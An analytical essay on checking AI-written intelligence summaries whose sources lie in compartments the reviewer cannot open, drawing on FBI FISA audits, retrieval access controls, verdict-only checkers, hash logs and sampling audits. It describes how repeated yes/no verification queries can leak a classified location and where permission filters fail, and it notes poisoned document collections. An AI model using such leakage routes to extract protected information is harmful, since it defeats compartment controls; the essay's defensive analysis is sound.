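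The error rate is more useful for judging summaries than the argument about tone. The 64 flagged assertions are 2.4 percent of 2,651, or 1.3 percent without the 29 that the FBI called minor spelling or date discrepancies. If each claim in an eight-claim summary independently had a 1.3 percent chance of being wrong after somebody had signed for it, about one summary in ten would contain an error. A commander might accept that in a morning briefing but not when deciding on a strike. The comparison is rough, because an FBI application is a different kind of document. The audits also can't show how many errors the procedure prevented, because nobody measured how many agents would have made without it.

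The procedure was also not designed to catch omissions. The U.S. government admitted to the court that its lawyers' accuracy reviews would miss relevant information absent from the file. It also admitted that many of the most serious problems in the four earlier applications were omissions. In May 2020 the department's lawyers began checking a sample of applications for completeness as well.

The FBI made several other changes in July 2021. Case agents now usually swear to the applications themselves, and they must mark each factual assertion that needs a document, for example by numbering it. Each renewal gets its own file, normally an electronic one that inspectors can read remotely. DOJ OIG closed five of its ten recommendations because of such changes but kept open the one on supervisors' reviews. It had generally found no evidence of those reviews except a signature on the form, and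 it concluded that the revised policy was still inadequate.

### What the statement must contain

A signature under "the report supports this" would repeat the weakness of the supervisors' form. A useful attestation records what the signer looked at and what she found. For the launchers it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, word for word | "Eight launchers probably arrived at the port on Tuesday night." |
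| Source identifier | Issuing agency, report number, 12 November |
| Passage | The sentences on the arrival, copied in full |
| Caveats | Source heard this from a colleague and did not see the launchers |
| Search for contrary reporting | All reporting on the port from 9 to 13 November that the signer may see; one satellite image from Wednesday shows an empty quay |
| Signer and time | Name, role, whether she prepared the summary, 13 November, 14:10 |

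The exact wording matters because a model may phrase the same point differently in each draft. If someone reruns the tool and "probably" disappears, the old signature no longer covers the sentence. The FBI agents who didn't recheck old facts made a related mistake by relying on an earlier check for a later document. The time of signing also matters, because a report that arrives at 15:00 may contradict a sentence that was fair at 14:10.

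The identifier shows that the report exists and lets an inspector find it. The copied passage lets the inspector check the signature in a minute or two. It is also some evidence that the signer opened the report, but only if she selects the passage herself, so the tool should not fill it in automatically. The caveats need their own entry because a signer can truthfully say "yes, the source supports the claim" and still leave out how the source knew. The application about the provocative remarks would have passed a yes-or-no check.

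The search entry is the hardest to complete because nobody can certify that no contrary report exists. The person attesting can certify only which places and dates she searched, and with what permissions. Without this entry, an attestation would not catch the missing image of the quay, just as the Woods procedures did not catch omissions.

Much of this would be as secret as the report itself, so the full statement would stay inside the compartment, just as the FBI keeps the supporting documents in its files. The reviewer would get a shorter version. He needs at least the exact claim, a general caveat such as "second-hand", the result of the search in terms he is allowed to see, and someone to call with questions. If the signer can't tell him about the empty quay in any form, she should refuse to sign until the author has softened the sentence enough to be fair given that evidence.

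Someone outside the chain must also read the full statements from time to time. Of the 209 errors that the department reported to the court, 162 related to concerns that the inspector general's auditors had raised first. Agents and supervisors had already signed for nearly all of these applications, and their signatures became informative only after others with access read the files.

### Who signs, and how many claims

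The person best placed to vouch for a summary is often the one who prepared it. She has the access and knows the subject, but she may also be sure of a fact without checking it again. DOJ OIG named this risk, confirmation bias, among the weaknesses of having case agents and their supervisors check their own investigation. In 30 instances, FBI field staff initially insisted that a statement the auditors had questioned was not an error, but department lawyers later decided that it was. One field office dismissed an omission as "subjective", but the lawyers found it material. Horowitz also found agents who had both written an application and handled the informant in it, so one person did a check meant for two.

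An analyst may find it easier to doubt a sentence written by an AI than one she wrote herself, but she also chose the question and wants the draft approved before the meeting. No FBI figure shows which effect is stronger. It is safer for another member of the compartment to sign, which is easy with twelve readers and may be impossible with three. If the analyst has to sign for her own summary, the attestation should state this so that the reviewer can give it less weight. The auditors recommended that the FBI consider some independent verification before filing, and in September 2021 the FBI was still evaluating how to do this.

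An independent signer may know too little. A security officer with access to the compartment can confirm that the report mentions eight long vehicles, but not that vehicles of that length are likely to be launchers. The FBI had this problem when headquarters managers swore to applications, since they typically lacked detailed knowledge of the case. Its 2021 change gave the sworn statement to someone who knows more about the case but is closer to the investigation, and so more exposed to confirmation bias.

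An agency can instead divide the claim among people who each sign for the part they know. Under the Woods procedures, prosecutors signed for the account of a prosecution and other field offices signed for their own cases, while the informant rule required only confirmation of the informant's background and reliability. For the launchers, the source's handler could sign that the source heard the story from a colleague, and a missile analyst could sign that the vehicles are probably launchers. The reviewer would then have to judge whether the two statements together support the sentence, which he can do without opening the report.

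The workload is a greater difficulty. If an office produces 50 summaries a day with 8 claims each, and a signer needs 5 minutes per claim, the checking takes about 33 hours a day, slightly more than four people could do in eight hours each. Five minutes may be enough to open a report and read the passage and its caveats, but hardly enough to search for contrary reporting as well. Adding ten minutes per claim for that search raises the total to 100 hours a day. The signers would also need access to the right compartments, and the people who have it are largely the same experts whose time the tool was supposed to save.

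The first 14 of the FBI's applications had about 189 factual assertions each, so at the same speed one reader would need almost 16 hours to check each application. The FBI can justify that for an order that allows up to 90 days of surveillance, but an office can't spend that long on a briefing that will be out of date tomorrow. Even so, DOJ OIG described FBI agents who had to assemble their files by hand while handling other urgent work. Signers who are short of time can spend one minute on each of 400 claims, and their signatures will look the same as those of signers who checked thoroughly.

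Requiring signatures only for claims the reviewer can't check himself would cut the 33 hours to about 13 if two claims in five rest on closed reports. That still leaves out any search for contrary reporting. An office could instead have someone sign only for the one closed claim that matters most to each summary's main judgment. Fifty such claims at 15 minutes each, including the search, would take 12.5 hours, or a full day for one person and half a day for another. The other closed claims would go out unsigned, unless software with access to the reports checked them and returned only a verdict.

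## The view that software with access can check for reviewers without it

Software can compare a sentence with a source report in seconds, while a signer needs minutes. It can also work inside a compartment without a security officer reading in another reviewer, and it can record every document it opens. Many people who build AI tools for classified networks therefore want the system itself to enforce access, attach sources and keep the records. A further step would be to let it check claims and give the reviewer only the result.

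The builders' argument begins with secrecy. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs Unstructured, a company that converts files so that AI tools can search them. If every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, Raymond warns, "Compartmentalization goes out the window". An analyst who covers Iraq could ask it for the real names of agents in Asia. Companies like his therefore keep secret documents out of the model's training and put them in a separate library for retrieval. The Iraq analyst's library holds no classified reports on China, so no question could make the assistant reveal one.

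Some builders claim much more. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, a program manager in the US Army's 7th Signal Command, promises answers in seconds with "every point sourced and verified", but offers no test results. In the system he describes, the model must find and cite documents before it answers, which would explain "sourced". Cleared analysts also correct the model during its training. But no step compares a finished sentence with the document it cites, as verification would require.

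### From a tagged document to a logged answer

Permission-filtered retrieval has four steps, and the reviewer sees none of them. The first is tagging. In Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026), Ron Wilcom, who directs innovation at the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, says that every document, and every passage cut from it, must be tagged with its classification, caveats, source system, compartments and existing access list. The passages need their own tags because the search returns passages, not whole reports.

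When the analyst asks a question, the system identifies her, for instance from a digital certificate, and looks up her clearance and compartments. Need-to-know is harder to determine because it depends on what she is working on that week. A system can approximate it from her assigned country or office, but this would let her see some reports she has no reason to read and keep her from a few she needs.

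The system then removes whatever she may not see, either during the search or after it. If the database compares tags during the search, it never returns a forbidden passage. But each policy change means rewriting the tags on every affected passage, and some rules, such as the originator's consent to a particular use, are hard to express as tags. It is easier to search everything and drop the forbidden passages afterwards, but by then the database has released the text, and only one filter keeps it from the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after the search as insufficient on its own. It rates separate stores as strong protection for the most sensitive material, though they require duplicate copies and a new store for each combination of compartments. Five compartments can combine in 32 ways, counting material that belongs to none of them.

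Wilcom argues against separate stores because they duplicate data and lose context. He considers a single index with strict filtering safer and easier to expand, but gives no measurements. His case is convincing for ordinary secret reporting but less so for compartments, because a faulty filter on a single index exposes everything in it, while a fault in one store exposes only that store.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) examines some newer filters that build access permissions into the lists of numbers a search uses to compare passages. In one variant, the software adds extra numbers representing an access group to each passage's list, and adds the same numbers to questions from people in that group. This raises the score of every passage in the questioner's group by *M*², where *M* is the weight of the extra numbers. Ordinary similarity lies between −1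 and 1, so a passage from her group scores at least *M*² − 1 and a passage from any other group scores at most 1. Once *M*² exceeds 2, every passage she may see ranks above every passage she may not. The software also rescales all the scores by the same factor, which doesn't change their order. But the method only ranks passages. If the search returns twenty and she may see only twelve, the other eight come from other groups unless a further check removes them.

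The researchers tested the published designs with three encoders, the models that turn text into numbers. The designs kept the groups well apart, and the searches remained useful. But a user with a few hundred matched examples could undo the protection, and the stored numbers could reveal which group a document belonged to. The matched examples would be hard to get, since the user would need help from whoever runs the database. The leak of group membership would worry an agency more, because the existence of some compartments is secret.

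Using a language model as the gatekeeper has worked less well. *ARBITER* (2025) reports that such a filter decided correctly in 85 percent of cases on an invented set of roles and documents, and acknowledges that it falls short of what deployment would need. Even with a perfect filter, a model can still combine or infer protected information from what it is allowed to read, as *Permit* (2026) points out. Some newer systems check permissions again just before the model reads a passage and remove sensitive names and details, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). In the port report, this step might well remove the mention of the colleague on the quay, which was the sign that the story was hearsay.

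Finally, the system writes a log. Wilcom wants each entry to record who asked what, which model answered, what data the search retrieved and which filters applied. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent researcher's apparently untested proposal, adds the version of each source and the reason for allowing, denying or redacting it. The record of denials could show an inspector what was omitted, such as Wednesday's image of the empty quay, which the filter had held back. But it would also list reports that the analyst is not allowed to know exist, so she could not read her own log in full.

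### Whose permissions apply

The filter applies one person's permissions, but a summary goes to others. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an AI agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent uses her permissions, which cover salary records, so it might post salaries to everyone in the channel. Many such agents get access through OAuth, a standard designed for software that acts for one person at a time. There is no standard way to restrict an agent to what every member of a group is allowed to see.

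*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes a strict rule for personal assistants that remember conversations. An item may enter the model's input only if everyone who will see the answer was already entitled to see the item. When the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public items. In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden item got through. Liu acknowledges that this follows from the design, since the software only compares lists of people. The result therefore shows that the program carries out the rule, but not how it would perform in real use. For intelligence summaries, the rule would limit the model to sources that every reader may see, which can exclude a report that would have corrected the summary.

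Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, separate permission to read a document from permission to pass it on, so each handover needs its own authorization. The author's permissions would determine what the model may read, and a second decision would determine who may receive the draft. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), also about AI assistants, offers a default for that second decision. Text derived from several sources takes its permitted readers from those sources, and the software refuses to store an item if it can't establish who may see it. Someone can then grant an exact set of people access to one particular text.

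Suppose the port summary used five reports. Three were open to 200 people, and the other two came from different compartments, with only four people cleared for both. By default, only those four may see the draft. If the reviewer is not one of them, he can see a version only if an official releases it to him.

To be safe, the software has to count everything the model read as a source, not only what it cited. Deleting the sentences that cite the two closed reports would not be enough, because the model may have written "possibly" in a sentence that cites only open reports because it had also read the intercept about wooden decoys. Liu had a similar problem with summaries that mixed several conversations. The software there could not trace each fact to a source, so it withheld the summaries from everyone but the assistant's owner.

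Software that checks the summary needs its own permissions. The reviewer's don't cover the closed reports, and with the author's it would miss anything she can't see. An agency could create a separate account that can only fetch reports for checking. A single account for all compartments would be as attractive a target as an officer who reviews ten of them, so running a separate checker inside each compartment would be safer.

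### The verdict-only check

In a verdict-only check, the reviewer works on SIPRNet and the cited report is on JWICS. His tool sends the sentence about the launchers and the report number through a controlled transfer point. Software on JWICS fetches the report, finds the relevant passage and has a model judge whether it supports the sentence. The software then sends back one of two fixed answers, "supported" or "not supported". The reviewer needs to see only the sentence, the report number and the answer. He doesn't need a read-in or a JWICS terminal, and the check takes him very little time.

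Checkers that could do the comparison already exist. Adams and Banerjee (2026) describe one, HemingwAI, which their employer, the contractor ASRC Federal, built to run on isolated networks. It splits a model's answer into separate claims, looks up reference documents for each, and labels the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. On random samples of 100 from a public set of questions and answers, it detected false statements 11 to 21 percent more accurately than a small open model working alone. The company ran this test itself, against a modest baseline and without classified reporting. HemingwAI also shows its user the details behind each label, so an agency would have to remove that display if reviewers were to see only the verdict.

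"Supported" can also mean several things. If the checker is told only to check whether the passage mentions eight launchers arriving on Tuesday, it will approve a sentence that omits that the source heard this secondhand. The reviewer should be able to read the checker's instructions, which need not be secret. They could require, for example, that a sentence include every limit the source places on his own knowledge. Even then, the verdict covers only the cited report. The checker would have to search separately for the image of the empty quay, and telling the reviewer that it had found contrary evidence would disclose more than a verdict on a citation.

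A checker will also approve a sentence that accurately repeats a planted report. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 studies in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and found far more work on contaminating a collection of documents than on protecting it. Of 64 studies of attacks, 42 covered attacks that begin by contaminating the collection, while only 4 of 56 studies of defenses dealt mainly with its integrity and the origin of its documents.

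### What the answer gives away

An undated post on a blog hosted by Canisius University in New York State describes a thought experiment in which a model on a secret network sends its answers to a top secret model to have their classification checked. If the higher model replied that an answer contained top secret information, the author argues, the lower system would itself become top secret, and staff would have to take it offline and clean it. A verdict on a citation creates a similar problem. A sentence on SIPRNet may be only a guess until a verdict of "supported" confirms that higher-level reporting exists and agrees with it. "Not supported" also reveals information, because the checker must have had a report to compare.

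How much a verdict discloses depends on who wrote the sentence. If the reviewer has already received the author's draft, with an endnote giving the report number, he knows that the report exists and roughly what it concerns, so a verdict on a sentence from that draft adds little. The danger is greater if he can submit any sentence he likes.

Suppose a closed report places the missile battalion in one of 1,024 numbered map squares. Someone could submit the sentence "The battalion is in squares 1 to 512," and either answer would rule out half the squares. Ten such answers would leave a single square, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, even though no passage from the report has left JWICS. Fewer answers are needed if each is more detailed. With three labels like HemingwAI's, seven could in principle be enough, since 3⁷ is 2,187. With a confidence score from 0 to 100, two could be enough.

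Similar leaks have appeared in research on systems that write full answers. Xu and colleagues describe studies in which the answers showed whether a particular document was in the collection, and others in which repeated questions recovered parts of its content. A checker with only two possible answers would leak more slowly, but that restriction wouldn't help much if it could be asked an unlimited number of questions.

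The rules don't settle how to classify a verdict. In March, the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the American classification system, confirmed that existing safeguarding and access requirements apply to AI systems used with classified information, but its notice contains nothing specific about verdicts (ISOO, 2026). Under ODNI's rule for models that could reveal classified data, the verdict would probably be marked as highly as the report unless classification guidance justified a lower marking. Without such guidance, the verdict might have to stay on JWICS, where the reviewer could not read it.

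### Limiting the leak

The simplest safeguard is for the software to check only sentences from drafts that the author has released to the reviewer. The reviewer then can't use it to narrow down a map square, but he also can't ask his own questions. The most useful question might be whether the source saw the launchers himself.

If an agency lets reviewers ask whatever they like, it can cap the number of answers. Three answers that each halve the possibilities leave 128 of the 1,024 squares, though a lucky guess at the right square would reveal it at once. The cap has to apply to each report, not each reviewer, because ten reviewers with one question each could pool their answers. This restricts checking most for the most important reports. A report that twenty summaries cite would reach its cap early in the day, and later summaries that cite it would go unchecked. Repeating a stored answer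 to an identical sentence discloses nothing new, but models seldom phrase a claim the same way twice.

An agency can also have an officer on the higher network release each verdict. If an office handles 400 claims a day and two in five rest on closed reports, the officer would have 160 verdicts to approve, which takes two hours and forty minutes at a minute each. A minute is enough to see that a sentence looks ordinary, but the officer would have to open the report to judge whether "supported" would confirm something the reviewer shouldn't know. At five minutes each, the work would take as long as signing for the same claims, so the officer might as well sign an attestation, which gives the reviewer more information.

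The checker would reveal less if it returned one answer for the whole summary, either "all closed claims supported" or "not all supported". The office would then send down 50 answers a day instead of 160. A "no" doesn't tell the reviewer which sentence failed, but the author works on JWICS and is allowed to see the reports, so the software can give her the result for each claim and she can correct the draft before it goes down. She could also keep rewording a sentence until it passes, and "military equipment may have arrived" will pass more easily than "eight launchers arrived". The reviewer should therefore be told how many attempts the draft needed, and an inspector should be able to see the earlier versions. For routine summaries, this seems better than a cap or an officer's release, because the person who gets the detail already has permission to see it.

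These limits apply only to reviewers who lack permission to see the sources. A reviewer who has permission but only fifteen minutes to check a summary should get the passage beside the sentence, with its source descriptor, because a verdict alone would hide text he is entitled to read.

### What a hash proves

A reviewer who can't open a report can still hold its hash, a short string of characters computed from the document. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a document of any length into 64 characters in the usual notation, and changing one comma in the document produces an entirely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct another document with the same hash or to recover a long report from its hash. Short or predictable text is less safe, because someone can hash likely guesses and compare the results.

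*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes to build a version log. The entry for each new version contains a hash that covers the text, author, time and previous entry, so a change to an old version breaks every later link in the chain. Another record does the same for the state of the whole collection. Whenever an AI agent uses a document, a log records which version the agent received.

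Suppose the port summary's endnote includes such a hash. Months later, an inspector with access hashes the copy of the report in the agency's archive and gets the same 64 characters. This shows that the archived text is the one the tool logged, and that it existed when the tool made the entry. Together with the retrieval log, it shows that the text went into the model's input. It doesn't show that the report supports the claim about the launchers, or even that the model relied on it for that sentence. The hashes would also match if the summary had turned hearsay into an eyewitness account, or if the source had invented the report.

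The hash chain reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it. An administrator who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute every hash after it. To catch this, someone outside the administrator's control must have a copy of the latest hash from before the change. A reviewer without access can keep that copy, since the hash of a long report reveals nothing about its content.

The record has to be made at the time of the search, because repeating the search later may not return the same documents. Sulpovar and colleagues repeatedly ran 50 questions against a collection of 1,060 synthetic documents. For 80 percent of the questions, a common kind of similarity search with realistic settings did not always return the same documents. On average, two runs shared about 61 percent of the documents that either returned, and in the worst case 21 percent. Sulpovar works for the company PromptOwl,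 and the experiment compares the team's own method with this kind of search, so the result needs to be independently replicated. If it holds on classified networks, an inspector who reruns an analyst's question could reach the wrong conclusion about whether the model received a particular report.

### Tracing a withdrawn report

Suppose the CIA learns in December that the port official invented his story, and it withdraws the report. It first marks the current version as withdrawn so that searches stop returning it. It also has to clear stored copies because, as Zhou and Zhang note, a saved result can remain after access to its source is lost. Then it looks up the report number in the retrieval log to find every summary whose author's search returned the report. The invented cases below show how well this works.

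| Summary | What the log contains | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Morning briefing | The search returned the report, and the sentence on the launchers cites it | The author corrects the sentence and tells the readers |
| Weekly port review | The search returned the report, but no sentence cites it | Someone with access judges whether it influenced the text |
| Regional assessment | The search never returned the report but did return the morning briefing | The author traces the claim to the briefing and corrects it |
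| Shipping note | The analyst pasted the report's text into the tool, so the log has no report number | Nobody finds the error from the log |

The reviewer of the morning briefing needs only a notice that the agency has withdrawn a source for the sentence on the launchers, not the report itself. Even from this he would learn that something went wrong with a source, so the notice would have to leave out the reason.

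A search for the report number alone will miss the regional assessment, because its author never received the port report. The log must also give each AI summary its own number and record when a later search returns it. Software can then follow the chain from the report to the briefing to the assessment, and on to any work that used the assessment.

The evidence that version logs prevent such errors is thin. Sulpovar and colleagues ran 30 questions against a collection that mixed outdated and current documents. When only approved, current versions were eligible, 97 percent of the answers passed, compared with 90 to 93 percent for a keyword search over all the documents. The gap is only one or two answers, and the team had designed the test to expose this failure.

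Pasted text is a harder problem. Daniel Suitor of the vendor Legion Intelligence points out in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* that an analyst who pastes the body of a report into an AI tool knows what she left out, but her reviewer doesn't. He wants the source's origin, handling restrictions and known limitations to stay attached to the text, along with a record of which AI suggestions the analyst accepted or rejected. An agency could partly solve this by blocking pasted text, or by having the tool compare it with the collection and attach the matching report number.

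Tracing also conflicts with a common security measure. German describes systems that often erase questions and answers at the end of each session, so that nothing secret stays in the tool's memory. An agency that wants to find every summary based on a withdrawn report has to keep at least the report numbers, versions and summary numbers for as long as anyone might act on a summary. That log would show which analysts had used which compartments and when, and a foreign intelligence service would value it almost as much as some of the reports.

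## The view that claims can be judged without seeing the source

Signers and checking software both have to open the report on the port. Without either, the reviewer has only the sentence, its endnote and whatever he can open himself. Intelligence officers often face the same limit with human informants. A case officer, who recruits and runs informants, can rarely enter the ministry where one works. He judges an informant's reports by how earlier ones turned out, how the informant answers questions, and what other sources report.

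In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI* (2026), O'Neil, Lawler and Mears argued that organizations should handle language models the way intelligence officers handle informants. Two of them once ran informants whose confident, detailed reports held up for months, but the informants had been filling gaps in their knowledge with inference, some of which turned out to be wrong. The essay recommends asking how a model has performed on the specific kind of task, questioning it in layers, saving the prompt, and checking later whether the answer held up.

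The advice is based on experience, and the essay offers no tests of it. Lawler spent 25 years as a CIA operations officer, Mears was the agency's chief of human capital, and O'Neil worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They write that they are not AI experts.

### What a reviewer can test from outside

A reviewer who cannot open the cited report can still test whether a claim is true. This differs from testing whether the report supports the claim, because a model can attach an invented report number to a true statement or accurately quote a false report.

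The most useful test is corroboration from reporting the reviewer can open. Suppose he finds a satellite image from Tuesday night showing eight long vehicles on the quay. The image supports the number, place and date, though wooden decoys would look much the same from above. The image and the port official are also very unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer now at the research organization RAND, gives a similar example in *Espionage in Our AI Future*. He imagines a country that hides its real phone calls among ten times as many AI-generated fakes. Interceptors could record every call without knowing which were real, while an informant might know that a call took place but not what the callers said.

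Corroboration is best at catching contrary reports that the summary left out, provided that the reviewer searches for everything on the port and not just for matches. He would then find Wednesday's image of the empty quay, if he has permission to see it. The search may also cast doubt on a claim that the model invented or misread, because nothing else will support it. But a true claim from a uniquely placed source may also have no support elsewhere. Corroboration does not reveal a caveat that the summary dropped, although the caveat matters less once an image has confirmed the story.

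Checking a claim against known facts is quicker. The reviewer asks whether the port's cranes can lift a launcher, whether a suitable ship was in port, and whether the country owns eight launchers. This check can expose an invented citation or a misread report if the resulting claim is absurd, such as a sea delivery to an inland town. But language models generate likely text, so their errors tend to be plausible. Mulligan warns that a dishonest informant could give a model his colleagues' names, his organization's structure and his own past reports, and get back false stories that fit them.

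The consistency test also penalizes reports that are surprising but true. If the port has never handled missiles, a correct report of the first delivery will look less credible than a false report of another grain ship. The test can't detect a lost caveat, since "eight launchers arrived" fits the known facts equally well whether the source saw the launchers or only heard about them. It reveals contrary evidence only if the reviewer already knows about it.

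A third practice is to ask what else should be true if the claim holds. O'Neil and colleagues recommend a version of it, "what would disconfirm it?", and assert that it will catch more errors than any governance policy. Missing evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that the reviewer would have seen it if the claim were true. For example, a missile battalion would normally bring guards and fuel trucks. Suppose the reviewer thinks it 70 percent likely that the launchers came. He estimates that a clear image of the approach road would show such vehicles 90 percent of the time if the launchers had come, and 20 percent of the time if they had not. If the image shows none, he should lower his estimate that the launchers came to about 23 percent. If clouds had cut those chances to 30 and 5 percent, an image showing none should lower it only to about 63 percent.

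To answer this question, the reviewer has to look beyond the cited documents, so he can find contrary reporting that the summary omitted. He can also find that an invented or misread claim is probably false, though not how the error arose. To check for lost caveats, he can ask how anyone could know the claim. Few people could have seen a night delivery inside a fenced port, so he has reason to ask the author whether the source was one of them. He will learn that the source was repeating hearsay only if she is allowed to answer. These checks may miss a deliberate deception, because an army that ships wooden decoys can also send guards and fuel trucks to make them look real.

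O'Neil and colleagues also suggest questioning the model directly, for instance by asking what it assumes and what would change its conclusion. This works poorly for a reviewer without access. If the tool runs with his permissions, it never receives the closed report, and if it runs with the author's, its answers could disclose compartmented details. The author can question it safely and then check its answers against the report. She should ask once for evidence that the launchers arrived and once for evidence that they did not. If the model supports whichever claim she asks about, its agreement is not evidence that the claim is true.

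The reviewer's last option is to lower the stated confidence when a claim rests on one source he hasn't seen. This catches none of the four failures, but it warns the reader that one may have occurred. Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, wants analysts to state their confidence in the underlying intelligence and also in the prompt, the model and its output. ODNI's rules separate likelihood from confidence, and the warning belongs with confidence. If an eyewitness report would make the claim 75 percent likely and hearsay only 50 percent, a one-in-ten chance that the summary omitted that the report was hearsay lowers the likelihood only to 72.5 percent, which ODNI still classes as "likely".

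Reviewers should give the reason for the lower confidence level, such as "single source, which the reviewer could not open". If they mark every compartmented claim "low confidence" without a reason, commanders may start to ignore either the label or the best-placed sources.

### When two summaries agree

Circular reporting defeats corroboration by making one source look like several. Suppose a naval command's AI tool retrieves the port official's report, and its summary puts eight launchers at the port. A trade office's tool retrieves an assessment that relied on the same report, and its summary mentions missile equipment there. Someone removes the endnotes from both summaries when sanitizing them for the reviewer's network. The offices are far apart and use different tools, so the reviewer counts two sources. He can't tell from the summaries that both rest on one secondhand story.

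Mistaking a second summary of the same report for a separate source can cause a large error. Suppose the hidden report of launchers has a 70 percent chance of being right. Agreement from a separate source that would report launchers 80 percent of the time if they were there, and 20 percent of the time if they weren't, would raise that chance to about 90 percent. A second summary of the same report would agree whether the report was right or wrong, so the chance should stay at 70 percent. If the reviewer initially thinks the two summaries are as likely to share a source as not, he should settle on about 78 percent. This is slightly below the midpoint of 80 because the agreement makes a shared source more likely.

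When people wrote the summaries, a reviewer could sometimes tell from a copied phrase that two of them shared a source. A language model rephrases its source, so two summaries of the same report may have no sentence in common. A second model does not provide fully independent confirmation either. O'Neil and colleagues cite research in which the outputs of different models converged.

An agency could help without showing the reviewer either source. Software on JWICS could compare the retrieval logs of the two summaries, trace any earlier assessments back to the reports behind them, and return only "shared origin" or "none found". That answer would still disclose a little about reporting the reviewer cannot see, so it would need limits like those on a verdict-only check. The comparison would miss an informant who sells the same story to the CIA and a foreign service, because the two reports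 have different numbers. Only officers who know the informant's identity could connect them, and the foreign service may refuse to name him.

### Auditing a sample

The outside tests check one claim at a time and don't measure how often the tool errs. To measure that, an agency needs a sampling audit, in which people with access to the sources fully check a random sample of claims. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the Air Force's 55th Wing pose the research question of how to verify that language models meet ODNI's analytic standards. A sampling audit would answer part of that question.

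If auditors check 300 random claims and find no errors, the tool's true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so auditors can report 1 percent as a 95 percent upper bound. Dividing three by the number of claims checked gives a quick approximation of this bound.

If the auditors instead find six errors, their best estimate of the error rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent. If errors are independent, the chance that an eight-claim summary contains at least one is then 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 percent. Across the confidence interval, that chance ranges from about 5 to 30 percent.

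Errors may not be independent, since a badly scanned report could spoil every sentence that cites it. If errors always affected whole summaries, the same 2 percent error rate would mean that only 2 percent of summaries contained errors, but every claim in those summaries would be wrong. Clustering also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests, so auditors should check one claim from each of 300 summaries rather than every claim from 38.

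The problem is bigger for compartmented claims. If only 15 of the 300 claims came from compartments and all 15 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for compartmented claims would be about 18 percent. Even if one in ten were wrong, auditors who checked 15 would find no errors about a fifth of the time. The overall rate can hide this, because a 15 percent error rate on compartmented claims and 1 percent on the rest would average only 1.7 percent. There is reason to expect a difference, since compartmented reports may use unfamiliar terms and fewer reviewers can correct mistakes about them. Auditors therefore have to sample each compartment separately.

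The table shows how many error-free claims are needed to reach a given upper bound, and how long the work takes at 15 minutes per claim, including a search for contrary reporting.

| 95% upper bound | Claims, all correct | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 15 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 37 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 75 hours |

Checking five compartments at the 5 percent bound would take 295 claims and about 74 hours, less time than the busy office described earlier would spend in one day attesting to every claim. Reaching 1 percent in each would take about 374 hours. Auditors also need access to each compartment they check, so one team could do all the work only if its members were cleared for all five, which would make them valuable targets. A compartment that produces 20 claims a month would need three months to supply the 59 required for the 5 percent bound, and the agency might have replaced the model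 by then.

Auditors who check a sample of individual claims may never look for what a summary left out, such as an image of an empty quay, because an omission isn't part of any claim. They also have to draw a separate sample of whole summaries and search for what each one omits.

The reviewer can use the result without seeing any of the sources, as long as he has the rate, the sample size, the date and the model version. Figures for each compartment could reveal that a secret compartment exists, but the agency could avoid this by giving him only the highest upper bound among them.

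In an office that produces 400 claims a day, a 2 percent error rate means about eight wrong claims a day, but the reviewer can't tell from the rate which eight. The sentence on the launchers may be riskier than most because it depends on a hearsay report. Auditors could measure the error rate for hearsay claims separately, but they would need another sample. The rate is more useful to the official who decides whether an office should use the tool and which claims need a signature.

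### How far a model resembles an informant

Some of an informant handler's habits transfer well to checking AI-written summaries. A handler doesn't mistake fluency for knowledge, and he judges a source's reliability by subject, since a source may know the port well and the ministry badly. Mulligan supports the first habit by arguing that a listener cannot separate what tracks the truth from what merely persuades, so the more persuasive the speaker is, the less the listener should change her mind.

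Judging claims by the source's motives works less well for AI models than for human informants. Mulligan lists reasons why informants fabricate, including lost access, fear of dismissal, money, and work for the other side. A handler can use them to guess where the lies will be, for example by doubting an informant who changed jobs but reports as much as before. A model has no salary to protect, but O'Neil and colleagues see a parallel in training on human ratings, which rewards answers that please the user. This parallel may help reviewers predict that errors will lean toward what the question implied, but not which caveat a model will drop when it is neutrally asked to summarize the port reporting.

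A human source's reliability can change, but a handler who meets him regularly may notice. A supplier can replace an AI model overnight for every user. O'Neil and colleagues acknowledge this and advise treating an updated model as a new source whose old track record no longer counts. A model's track record also depends on the prompt and the search, so the same model may perform differently in two offices.

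The largest gap is the validation file, which records an agency's checks that an informant's information is accurate, authentic and free from undisclosed influence. Readers rely on these checks through the source descriptor. An AI summary may include the port official's descriptor, but it has none for the model.

Even the validation of human sources can be weaker than the analogy assumes. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of its Confidential Human Source Validation Processes* (2019) reported that, by the FBI's own count, nearly half of its long-term informants were awaiting an enhanced review in May 2019. Guidelines required this review every five years for anyone who had served longer than that. FBI headquarters had cut its validation staff from 213 in 2010 to 29. The reports on long-term informants covered one year of the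 file in depth and did not include corroboration, and staff told the auditors that the FBI discouraged them from recording conclusions.

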